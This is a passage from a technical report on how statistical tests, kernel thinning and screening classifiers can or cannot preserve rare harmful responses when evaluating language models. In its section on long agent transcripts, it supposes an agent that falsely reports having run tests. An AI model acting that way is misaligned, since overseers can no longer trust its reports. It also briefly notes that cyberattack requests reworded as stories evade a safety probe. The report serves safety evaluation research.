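A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the MMD between two different distributions isn't zero. Suppose one model never fails, and a second gives the same responses except for a harmful one in every 10,000. By the mixture identity from the previous section, the MMD between them is 0.0001 times the MMD between harmful and ordinary responses, so it is at most 0.00014 under any kernel that is never negative. The sampling error with a million responses is about seven times that maximum. The MMD also limits the difference between two failure rates, whereas an evaluator of rare failures cares about their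 ratio. Doubling a failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 produces the same MMD as raising it from 0.5 to 0.5001.

An extreme case is the kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. It can distinguish any two different distributions over texts. But if all n responses are different, every subset of m responses has the same MMD to the full set, √(1/m − 1/n), whether it contains all the failures or none. For 1,024 responses out of 1,048,576, this is 0.031. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that, in testing, kernels able to detect any difference with enough data may have little power in small samples. The identical-text kernel depends on exact duplicates, which a small sample may not contain.

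### Testing whether a new version differs from the old one

An evaluator can also use the MMD to compare two versions of a model. If the old version has passed a long safety evaluation, showing that the new version behaves the same way would save a lot of work. A two-sample test computes the MMD between responses from the two versions. If the value is larger than chance would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the versions are the same. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects this hypothesis when the versions do differ.

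Gao and colleagues developed their test to detect when companies that sell access to other developers' models change those models without telling customers. The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a random 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages. They sampled an average of 10 completions per prompt from each of the two models being compared, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens. The altered models either had weights stored at lower precision or added a watermark, a statistical signal that marks text as machine-generated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power over these alterations was 77.4%. Its power against 16-bit weights, the mildest alteration, was much lower.

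The test also detected further training. After only 42 training steps on computer code, it could tell Llama-3 8B from the original more than half the time, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it did so about 75% of the time.

The audit of 31 commercial endpoints mentioned in the first section cost less than a dollar per test. The 11 endpoints that failed differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

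MMD measures how much outputs differ, not how safe they are. The researchers plotted the MMD between pairs of endpoints against the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems, and found a moderate positive correlation (R² = 0.39). In several pairs the MMD was large but the accuracies were close, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem but in different ways. Similarly, a new version could write in a different style and be just as safe.

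Newer methods detect even smaller changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the evaluator only has to sample the first token a few times and compare it with earlier samples. They scored methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. With hourly checks, their method scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.61 for the same amount and 0.88 for $67. Their method still scored 0.87 when the model had been fine-tuned for only a single step. They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8.

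This much sensitivity is of limited use to an evaluator comparing two official versions of a model. The developer has trained the new version for far more than one step, so the test will almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the versions are the same, which the evaluator already knew was false.

### Changes that affect only some responses

A rare new failure leaves most responses unchanged. The closest research concerns providers who answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to mixtures of responses from full-precision and 8-bit versions of Llama models. When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. However, the 8-bit version is very similar to the original,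 so the test had to detect a small difference that was present in only a fifth of the responses.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this kind of mixing as the main threat and uses a different statistic. The auditor ranks the score of one response from the provider among the scores of many responses generated locally for the same prompt. If the provider is honest, every rank is equally likely.

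In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test on short responses, under more realistic conditions. Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, and an auditor should not flag them for it, so the researchers set each test's threshold high enough to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, neither test ever detected the substitution. The MMD test had only two responses per prompt, fewer than Gao and colleagues used, but a separate check with ten per prompt also had zero power, even with 25% of requests substituted.

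Their own method scores each response separately by how surprising it is under the advertised model, adjusts for the overall temperature, and counts the responses more than three standard deviations above the expected score. On short responses, this count detected a 10% substitution with power 0.33 for one advertised model and 0.89 for the other. On long responses, where the researchers did not run the other two tests, its power was 0.69 and 1.00. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any ordinary honest endpoint. Counting outliers works better here because ordinary variation in the other 90% of responses hardly affects the count but causes most of the noise in an average over all responses. But because it measures surprise rather than harm, the count can include harmless responses and miss harmful ones. One of the substitute models, an earlier release of the advertised one,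 went almost unnoticed on long responses when served from the developer's own platform.

### How many responses a test needs

Suppose the old version never fails and the new version is the same except for a new kind of failure at rate ε. The squared MMD between the two versions is ε² · M², where M is the MMD between the failures and ordinary responses. The test has to detect this in spite of sampling noise. If an evaluator samples n responses from each version and nothing has changed, the standard estimate of the squared MMD has a standard deviation of at most about

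√8 · (1 − average similarity) / n.

With an average similarity of one half and M = 1, the change equals this upper limit when n = 1.4/ε². Reliable detection requires a change about three times the limit, so n must be around 5/ε². A different kernel changes the constant but not the dependence on ε, so detecting a failure that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many responses.

Two experiments with larger samples can be used to check this estimate. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used the MMD to test whether a batch of user queries contained some from an attacker trying to copy the model. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, mixed texts from two OpenAI models and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare simple features of the texts, such as word counts. This test measures the largest gap between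 two cumulative distributions. Its sampling noise shrinks like 1/√n, as the MMD's does, so the same reasoning applies.

| Experiment | Texts per sample (n) | Share changed (ε) | n · ε² | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dima and colleagues, word count | 22,000 | 1% | 2.2 | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, MMD | 1,500 | 5% | 3.8 | 59% |
| Dima and colleagues, word count | 11,000 | 2% | 4.4 | 0% |
| Dima and colleagues, word count | 22,000 | 2% | 8.8 | 84% |
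| Dima and colleagues, word count | 11,000 | 3% | 9.9 | 97% |
| Liu and colleagues, MMD | 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 94% |

Detection becomes reliable in all of the experiments when n · ε² is around 10, although they differ in almost every other respect. The next table uses that value for the distribution test. For the judge, it uses 3/ε, the number of responses that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

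| Rate of the new failure | Responses per version, distribution test | Responses from the new version, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 billion | 30,000 |

The judge needs far fewer responses than the distribution test because harmless responses add no noise to its count of failures. One failure is enough to show that the new version can fail. If the old version also fails sometimes, detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, would require a judge to label about 325,000 responses from each version. The distribution test would still need about a billion, because it responds only to the difference between the two failure rates.

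These figures assume a judge that makes no mistakes. A classifier that takes little compute but has a 1% false-alarm rate would be much less effective. The figures also assume that the kernel has no special sensitivity to harm. Gao and colleagues mention building the kernel from an automatic check of each response, so that the MMD compares how often the two versions' responses pass. But if the check is a harm label, the evaluator would have to judge every response and could count the failures directly.

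### Thinning the samples before the test

Computing the MMD between two samples of a million responses takes about 2 × 10¹² kernel evaluations, and thinning can reduce this number. Carrell and colleagues also apply their thinning methods to two-sample testing. They build on Compress Then Test, which divides each sample into bins, thins every bin, and computes the MMD from the remaining points. The procedure then shuffles whole bins between the two samples and recomputes the MMD to find out how large it would be by chance alone. Shuffling whole bins takes less time than shuffling single points.

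By the triangle inequality, the MMD between two thinned samples differs from the MMD between the full samples by at most the sum of the two thinning errors. Comparing thinned samples therefore works well when the change is large compared with these errors. A new failure at a rate of one in 10,000 changes the MMD by at most 0.00014, whereas thinning a million responses to 1,024 might leave an error of about 0.007 in each sample. Keeping more responses reduces the thinning error, but the sampling error of the full samples remains. A thinned test runs faster than the full test but needs just as many responses to begin with.

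### Why "no difference found" does not mean "equally safe"

If the test does not reject, any difference is probably too small for that test to detect. With 250 responses from each version, as in the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, n · ε² reaches 10 only when ε is 20%, so a new failure in a tenth of all responses could easily go unnoticed. Someone who wanted a favourable result could get one by collecting very little data.

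The outcome also depends on the prompts, because two versions may continue Wikipedia articles in the same way but respond differently to a request for a weapon. And a comparison with the old version can't reveal failures that both versions share. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added attacker queries to the supposedly clean reference data. With a clean reference, the test detected about 60% of batches with 5% attacker queries. When the reference also contained 5% attacker queries, it detected 0.3%.

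A standard remedy for the first of these problems is the equivalence test. The evaluator assumes that the two versions differ by more than some tolerance, and concludes that they are similar only if the data rule this out. For the MMD, this means computing an upper confidence limit on the distance between the versions. With 1,048,576 responses from each, the sampling bound used by Nemmour and colleagues adds 0.0034 for each version, so the limit is at least 0.0067 even if the two samples match perfectly. An evaluator can turn this into a limit on harm only with a function such as g. If g has norm 1, then even with the best possible test result, the new version's failure rate could still be 0.67 percentage points above the average of g for the old one, which leaves room for a new failure in one of every 150 responses.

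## Can the kernel tell harmful responses from harmless ones?

If a harmful response and a harmless one have the same embedding, replacing one with the other changes none of the similarities, so the MMD stays the same. All the guarantees so far therefore depend on the kernel. The single-function bound and the certificate are both proportional to the norm of a function that separates harmful responses from harmless ones, and this norm depends on where the embedding places them. Many of the earlier figures are based on an assumed norm of 1, which is close to the best case.

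### Distance, bandwidth and the norm

If a harmful response and the harmless response most similar to it have embeddings of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the embeddings is c, then the squared distance between them is 2 − 2c. The Gaussian kernel therefore gives the pair a similarity of s = exp(−(1 − c)/σ²). The inequality in the first section implies that a function that is 1 higher on the harmful response than on the harmless one has a norm of at least 1/√(2 − 2s).

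| Cosine between the two embeddings | Lowest norm, σ = 1 | Lowest norm, σ = 0.3 | Lowest norm, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.96 | 3.57 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 6.73 | 2.29 |

A common default for σ is the typical distance between two points, which is 1 if the typical cosine is 0.5. At that bandwidth, a single pair with a cosine of 0.999 makes the guarantees nearly useless. With 1,024 responses kept out of a million, Dwivedi and Mackey's single-function bound would allow an error of 28 percentage points.

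Narrowing the bandwidth lowers the norm for a single pair but gives nearly all pairs of responses a similarity close to zero. At σ = 0.1, even two responses with a cosine of 0.9 have a kernel similarity of only 0.00005. Kernel halving then has almost no similarity between responses to balance, and representing the harm indicator takes a separate bump for each failure. With 105 unrelated failures, the indicator's norm is about 10.2, and uniform subsampling always has the stronger guarantee once the norm exceeds 2.3.

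A good bandwidth is wider than the distances among the harmful responses and narrower than the distances from harmful responses to harmless ones. Some embeddings allow no such bandwidth. An evaluator with labelled examples can check using the matrix K of their pairwise similarities and the vector y of their labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If K is invertible, the smallest norm of any function that matches the labels is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). The smallest norm for the full response set is at least this large, because each further response adds a condition that the function must meet.

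### Harmful answers and refusals

The most favourable evidence comes from Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty's *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026). They sampled 1,024 responses per prompt from Llama-2-13B-Chat, embedded each response as the average of the model's final-layer hidden states, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions for three prompts that a safe model should refuse. For most prompts, the unsafe responses formed compact clusters largely separate from the safe ones. Some plots showed overlap, which Hajra and colleagues think a more expressive embedding might reduce.

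If this holds in general, a moderately wide kernel can treat the failures on a prompt as a group, and the harm indicator may have a fairly small norm. The evidence is limited, though, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may refuse in less uniform ways. The projection method, UMAP, is designed to keep near neighbours together but doesn't preserve larger distances, so a gap in the plot may not be the same size in the original space. The unsafe responses were also common enough to form visible clusters among 1,024 points. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would be absent from about nine in ten such plots.

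Most safe responses to prompts like these are refusals, which have little in common with step-by-step instructions for identity theft, so almost any embedding should separate the two. Separating harmful responses from harmless ones is harder in an evaluation of medical advice or programming, where the harmless responses are full answers too.

### Wording and topic

Developers usually train and test embedding models on tasks such as search, where texts on the same topic should be close together. The resulting embeddings can be weak at reflecting distinctions that matter to safety. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The negation had the higher cosine similarity to the headline in eight of nine embedding models, and the two were equal in the ninth. On a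 larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar in meaning, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. Embeddings therefore register negation, but often less strongly than a change of wording.

A single word can have even less effect in a longer text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same sentence after "not" was inserted. This was higher than the 0.96 between two affirmative versions that differed by two words.

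In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a deployed check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and should raise an alarm if the meaning has changed. The check missed all 56 changes in the test. One change turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into one to administer it, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. At σ = 1, a function that separates this pair has a norm of at least 3.6.

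This is partly because reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, whereas paraphrasing it changes most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap in wording, the two best embedding models separated them with an area under the ROC curve between 0.79 and 0.90. These figures are rough because there were only 10 pairs in each condition, but they suggest that good embeddings contain the distinction and that differences in wording, which are common among sampled responses, usually outweigh it.

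Artificial failures can make an embedding look better than it is. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether factual errors can be detected from the similarity between an answer and its source documents, together with related scores. When the wrong answers came from other questions, the method caught about 95% of them with no false alarms. On ChatGPT's own errors, it had to flag every correct answer to reach a similar detection rate. With a threshold that caught 67% of the errors, it still flagged about 78% of correct answers, compared with 7% for a language model judge. An evaluator who tests a kernel by planting harmful responses in a harmless set should therefore use real model failures.

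Selecting by an unsuitable embedding can be worse than selecting at random. In *CoT-Core*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, from a fifth of its questions. Random choice gave an average error of 0.0063, while clustering the questions by their embeddings and taking one from each cluster gave 0.0252. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, clustering did about as well as random choice. On MMLU, the clustering error was lower, at 0.0154, with only a tenth of the questions, which suggests a systematic bias. KT-SPLIT cannot have this bias, because it gives every response the same chance of selection, but KT-SWAP could.

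### When the harm is a small edit

The worst case for a kernel is a harmful response that differs from a harmless one in a single detail, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise correct medical answer. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is somewhat harder than the kernel's task, since an embedding could place "5 mg" and "50 mg" apart without encoding which one answers a question. But a kernel would still have to group the dangerous doses together, and whether a given dose is dangerous depends on the drug.

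*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 646 pairs of medical answers in which one version has a small factual error. About 54% of the errors are wrong terms and 30% are wrong numbers or doses. Detectors that used only embeddings had macro F1 scores (an average over the two classes) of 41% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. Three annotators with biomedical training, who saw a retrieved passage from the literature, scored only 53% by majority vote. A language model scored 91% when it had the correct passage, so a careful judge of medical answers needs reliable reference material as well as time.

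Code has the same problem. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) compared vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 under CodeBERT, a language model for code. At σ = 1, a function in the kernel's space that separates a pair this close has a norm of at least 20. With all 1,048,576 responses kept, the sampling bound on the MMD is 0.0034, so the certificate from the previous section gives an upper limit of about 20 × 0.0034, or 7%. Thinning the set to 1,024 responses could raise the limit to more than 20%.

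Such closeness can hide common failures as well as rare ones. Suppose 10% of a model's programs contain a vulnerability, and each has a harmless twin at the average similarity that Farhad and Dass measured. Replacing every vulnerable program with its twin would lower the failure rate from 10% to zero but change the MMD by at most 0.005, which is less than the 0.007 error that thinning a million responses to 1,024 might introduce. KT-SPLIT would still be unbiased, but it would choose between a vulnerable program and a harmless twin with nearly equal probability, so the kernel would do little to balance the failure rate.

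Some embedding models place all code close together. A narrower bandwidth would help with that, but other evidence suggests that scale isn't the only problem. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), classifiers trained to distinguish vulnerable from patched code were only 60% to 63% accurate and flagged about 40% of the patched samples as vulnerable. *GraftyVul* (2026) reports that direct embeddings of code group programs mainly by language and syntax. Embedding a written summary of the flaw instead raised the area under the ROC curve for recognising related vulnerabilities from 0.624 to 0.761 on a mostly Python dataset. But an evaluator using this method on a response set would need a model to read every program and describe its flaw, which is close to judging every program.

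Long agent transcripts also dilute the effect of a single harmful passage on the embedding. For example, an agent might complete a hundred steps correctly and then falsely report that it ran the tests. If the transcript's embedding is the average of 100 passage embeddings, with a typical cosine of 0.5 between passages, replacing one passage with an unrelated one moves the average by only about 0.014. The cosine between the two transcripts is then 0.9999, and at σ = 1 the norm is at least 71. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) describes this effect in document search, where a decisive passage loses influence because the whole document has only one embedding.

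The position of the passage matters too. A false report of success usually comes at the end of a transcript, but search models favour documents with the relevant text near the beginning, as Yu, Han and Park (2026) describe in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*. Training on data with relevant text in all positions reduced this sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%.

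Embedding each passage separately avoids the dilution, and *Lost in a Single Vector* improved search by combining passage-level evidence. An evaluator could thin passages instead of transcripts. But if every transcript has 100 passages, and one transcript in 10,000 contains a false claim in a single passage, then only one passage in a million contains a false claim.

### Sparse features instead of dense embeddings

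Training an embedding to be more sensitive to small changes can make it worse at search (*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, 2026). Cao instead gave more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, which improved the results considerably without retraining. But the evaluator has to know in advance which distinction to emphasise.

Sparse autoencoders can distinguish texts in more ways. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once and many of which have a meaning people can recognise. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B read each text and recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. Because they took the maximum rather than the average, a feature that is strongly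 active in only one sentence is not diluted by the rest of a long response.

They compared these features with ordinary dense embeddings on six collections of 10,000 texts, which included chatbot responses and reasoning traces. The task was to find texts with a given property, such as a tone or style of reasoning. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the sparse features returned one in which a model was repeating itself. The sparse features matched or outperformed the other methods, and did especially well on text from language models. In clustering, dense embeddings grouped solutions to mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time, while sparse features could group them by how the solution was written.

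A safety evaluator wants this sensitivity, since a request for a weapon and a refusal to help with one share a topic. But a kernel that uses all features equally would still miss small edits. If a harmful response has 201 active features and its harmless counterpart lacks only the one that signals harm, they share 200 of 201. With that fraction as the kernel similarity, the norm is at least 10. To lower it, the evaluator must give more weight to the features that signal harm, which requires knowing what kinds of harm to look for.

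The feature list may also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues used a published autoencoder whose developer had removed "a significant portion of harmful features", the ones a safety evaluation would need most. The features take more compute than dense embeddings, and the service that provided them could process at most 2,048 tokens of each text. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the method finds harmful responses that occur at rates near one in 10,000.

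### Adding the judge's label to the kernel

An evaluator could avoid the problem of finding a suitable embedding by putting the judge's label into the kernel. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and let

k′(x, y) = (1 − w) · k(x, y) + w · [1 if x and y have the same label, otherwise 0].

k′ is a valid kernel because it is a sum of two kernels, and k′(x, x) is still 1. It makes the harm indicator an easy function whatever the responses look like. After subtracting a constant, which does not affect the error, the indicator has a norm of at most 1/√(2w). For w = ½ this bound is 1, even if every harmful response has the same embedding as a harmless one.

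The new MMD also has a simple form. If p is the failure rate in the response set and q the failure rate in the thinned set, then

MMD′² = (1 − w) · MMD² + 2w · (p − q)².

With w = ½, the two failure rates can therefore differ by at most MMD′, without any assumption about the embedding. As w approaches 1, k′ becomes the pass-or-fail kernel that Gao and colleagues mention, whose MMD can be zero for two very different sets of responses.

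But computing k′ requires a label for every response, and an evaluator with all the labels already knows the failure rate. A person could read all 105 harmful responses in under two hours.

The label also doesn't help the thinned set keep those responses. With w = ½ and p = 0.0001, the label term in the formula is 0.00000001 if the thinned set of 1,024 contains no failures and 0.00000077 if it contains one. Adding the label therefore makes KT-SWAP even more likely to discard the last failure. For KT-SPLIT, the label could at best spread the failures evenly over the candidates, which barely helps at this size.

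A more practical version replaces the judge's label with a risk score from a small classifier, which can process a million responses quickly, and uses the careful judge only on the thinned set. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the failures and 1% of the harmless responses. It then flags about 10,570 responses, of which 84 are real failures, and misses the other 21 failures. With the flag included in the kernel, the thinned set will contain flagged responses in the right proportion, or about 10 out of 1,024. The chance that at least one of those 10 is a real failure is only about 8%. The flag doesn't help select the 21 missed failures, because they are unflagged, like most harmless responses.

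Even an accurate risk score therefore helps little when the aim is to match proportions. To find more failures, the evaluator has to select a higher proportion of high-risk responses than the full response set contains, and the MMD penalises this difference.

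## How can a small subset be chosen so that rare failures stay in it?

A representative subset keeps each kind of response in roughly its original proportion, so at a failure rate of one in 10,000, a subset of 1,024 usually contains no failure. A subset for finding failures has to over-represent them. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to favour some responses over others, such as a rough estimate of how likely each one is to be harmful or an assumption that harmful responses look unusual.

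### What benchmark compression preserves

Most studies of benchmark compression try to reproduce average scores and model rankings. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compressed six safety benchmarks. They modelled the probability P that a model responds safely to a prompt as a logistic function of a(θ − b), where θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A program then picked the prompts that give the most information about θ, calculated as a²P(1 − P). On AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark of 5,694 prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater also used, six prompts per model produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking.

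Rankings are easy to preserve. With 38 prompts, random selection reached a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive method. But Broadwater and Broadwater measured a failure rate of 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B, and at that rate, 38 responses have only about a one in five chance of including a failure.

The information formula also makes rare failures less likely to be selected. A prompt with P = 0.9999 has 1/2,500 of the information of an equally sharp prompt with P = 0.5. Spagliardi and colleagues build their reusable subsets by first discarding every prompt on which the models' results have a variance of 0.01 or less. With 29 to 82 models per benchmark, this removes exactly the prompts on which all models behaved alike, including those that every model has handled safely so far. These prompts cannot help rank the models already tested, but a new model's failure on one of them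 would be important.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, tested prompt selection methods on 18 models, using 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. Their best method chose 80 prompts that predicted a model's overall score with an average relative error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random selection. On separate capabilities, such as coding or mathematics, the error was 14.1% for their method and 21.3% for random selection. They warn that errors on different capabilities can cancel in the overall score. With 200 prompts, the method with the lowest overall error (4.8%) was no better than random selection on separate capabilities, with an error of 20.2% compared with 17.4%. Similarly, a subset could contain too many failures of one kind and none of another, and still match the pooled failure rate.

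### Screening every response first

An evaluator can run a lightweight classifier over the whole response set, send every flagged response to the careful judge, and thin only the rest. Each judged response then has a weight equal to the number of responses it represents. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the classifier flags 80% of the 105 failures and 1% of the harmless responses. The 10,570 flagged responses each have weight 1. If the evaluator keeps 1,024 of the other 1,038,000, each kept response has a weight of about 1,014. The estimated number of failures is the sum of the weights of all responses that the judge labels harmful.

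The evaluator can use kernel thinning for the unflagged responses. The guarantees of Dwivedi and Mackey still apply, because the flags do not depend on the algorithm's random choices. Thinning may give better averages for gradual scores such as tone, but the chance of catching a failure that the classifier missed stays at about 2%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report realistic error rates in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks. It missed 42.5% of attacks that another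 model had rewritten as parts of a story.

| Classifier | Flagged responses | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Time to judge the flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of failures found, 1% false alarms | 10,570 | 84 | 21 | 176 hours |
| Probe's rates for direct attacks | 7,440 | 96 | 9 | 124 hours |
| Probe's rates for reworded attacks | 7,400 | 60 | 45 | 123 hours |

The last two rows apply rates measured on prompts to a set of responses, where the rates may differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes for model outputs. Its training method smooths the scores over consecutive tokens so that an isolated spike does not raise an alarm. Smoothing should reduce false alarms, but it might hide a failure consisting of a single wrong word or number.

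False alarms are more common when harmless and harmful texts share a topic. The probe built by Kramár and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 6.7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity. At that rate, it would flag about 70,000 harmless responses, which would take a person nearly 1,200 hours to judge. Kramár and colleagues also had a language model classify the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

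A poor classifier can make screening nearly useless. *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of detecting pop-up overlays on web pages, tested a small network as a first screen on 2,364 pages. To keep every true overlay, the screen had to forward 98.9% of the pages, and a threshold that halved the number forwarded lost about a third of the overlays. Rejected pages were not checked again in that design. In a safety evaluation, keeping a sample of the unflagged responses gives each missed failure at least a small chance of reaching the judge.

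### How to divide the judging time

Screening finds failures well but does not establish how common they are. In the example with 80% recall, the judge flags 84 of the failures, so the failure rate is at least 0.008%. If a uniform sample of 1,024 unflagged responses contains no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.29% for the unflagged responses and about 0.30% for the whole set. In the 2% of runs where the sample includes a missed failure, the estimated total jumps from 84 to about 1,098, roughly ten times the true number. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate, so the estimate is correct on average.

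An evaluator who mainly wants the failure rate should judge fewer flagged responses and more of the others. Under standard sampling theory, the best split makes the number judged in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. The table compares three ways to use the same total of about 11,600 judgements, assuming there are 105 failures and the classifier's error rates are known.

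| Responses judged | Failures found, on average | Typical error in the estimated number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen uniformly | 1.2 | 97 |
| Every flagged response and 1,024 others | 84 | 146 |
| 1,940 flagged responses and 9,650 others | 16 | 51 |

Judging every flagged response gives the worst estimate of the total because it leaves only 1,024 judgements for finding the 21 missed failures, which cause nearly all the uncertainty.

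Screening also reduces the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly labels one harmless response in 1,000 as a failure would make about 1,050 of these mistakes on the full set, ten for every real failure. On the flagged responses, it would make about 10, compared with 84 real failures. This assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both sets, which is optimistic because it may be more likely to mislabel harmless responses that the classifier wrongly flagged.

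### Selecting for diversity

If nobody has a usable classifier, the evaluator can choose responses that differ from each other. Greedy k-centre, a common method, repeatedly adds the response farthest from those already chosen. Facility location instead maximises the total similarity between each response and the kept response nearest to it. Adding the response that most increases this total at each step reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total. A second refusal adds almost nothing if the subset already contains a similar one, so common responses take up few places.

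The model from the section on rare failures shows when this helps. In that model, 90% of the responses are near-identical refusals, and the rest are 105 failures and about 105,000 harmless responses that resemble nothing else. Similarity is 1 between near-copies and 0 otherwise, and the methods break ties at random. The table gives the chance that a subset of 1,024 responses includes at least one failure.

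| The 105 failures | Uniform subsampling | Facility location | k-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are near-copies of each other | 9.8% | 100% | 1% |
| Resemble nothing else | 9.8% | 64% | 64% |
| Look like the refusals | 9.8% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first row, facility location picks a refusal and then a failure, because one failure covers 104 others. The k-centre method gives the group of failures no priority over any single odd response. In the second row, selecting for diversity does better than uniform subsampling because the refusals take one place instead of about 920. In the third row, a single response, almost certainly a refusal, represents both the refusals and all the failures. Selecting for diversity is therefore much worse than uniform subsampling for the small edits described in the previous section.

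Real similarities are rarely 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues found that, with ordinary embeddings, the first few choices capture nearly all the attainable value, because one well-placed prompt is somewhat similar to most others. They therefore keep only the largest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero. If they keep too few, every candidate scores equally well, so the order of selection becomes largely arbitrary.

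Hajra and colleagues found direct evidence that diversity helps to find failures. They compared compact, semantically diverse sets of responses with large-scale plain sampling on several safety benchmarks. The diverse sets exposed harmful behaviour about as often, using 8% to 29% of the computation. When both methods could produce only a limited number of responses, the diverse sets did better and covered a wider range of failures. Part of the reduction in computation comes from generating fewer responses, so an evaluator who has already sampled a million would reduce only the computation for judging. The result also concerns requests where harmful answers differ clearly from refusals, which is the most favourable case for this approach.

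A diverse subset gives no estimate of the failure rate, because selecting for diversity changes the proportions of different kinds of item. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* allows no two selected prompts to be close together, and its selection reduced the share of mathematics questions from 12.5% to 6.4% and raised that of biology questions from 5.9% to 11.7%. On average, random subsets of the same size gave a ranking of models slightly closer to the one from the full set. When Pan and colleagues selected a fifth of the MMLU questions with k-centre, the average error in models' scores was 0.0317, five times that of random selection. Weighting each kept response by the number of responses that are closer to it than to any other kept response can correct the proportions, but it gives the right failure rate only if neighbouring responses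 have the same label.

### Weighted subsets

In an unweighted subset of 1,024 responses, one failure always represents a rate of about 0.1%, and leaving it out often lowers the MMD. With unequal weights, one failure can represent a rate of 0.01%, so leaving it out no longer lowers the MMD. Keeping it hardly lowers the MMD either, because a group with such a small weight has little effect on it.

Suppose again that the 105 failures are near-copies of each other, in a set with 90% refusals. If the weights must add up to 1, the weighted subset with the lowest MMD contains one failure, with a weight of about 0.0002. This implies a failure rate twice the true one, while the best unweighted subset implies a rate ten times the true one. The weighted rate is still too high because the kept responses must also carry the weight of the odd responses left out, of which there are about 104,000. Replacing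 the failure with another odd response would raise the MMD by only 0.000005, so an approximate search could easily miss this solution. If a thinning algorithm has already dropped every failure, reweighting the subset cannot restore any.

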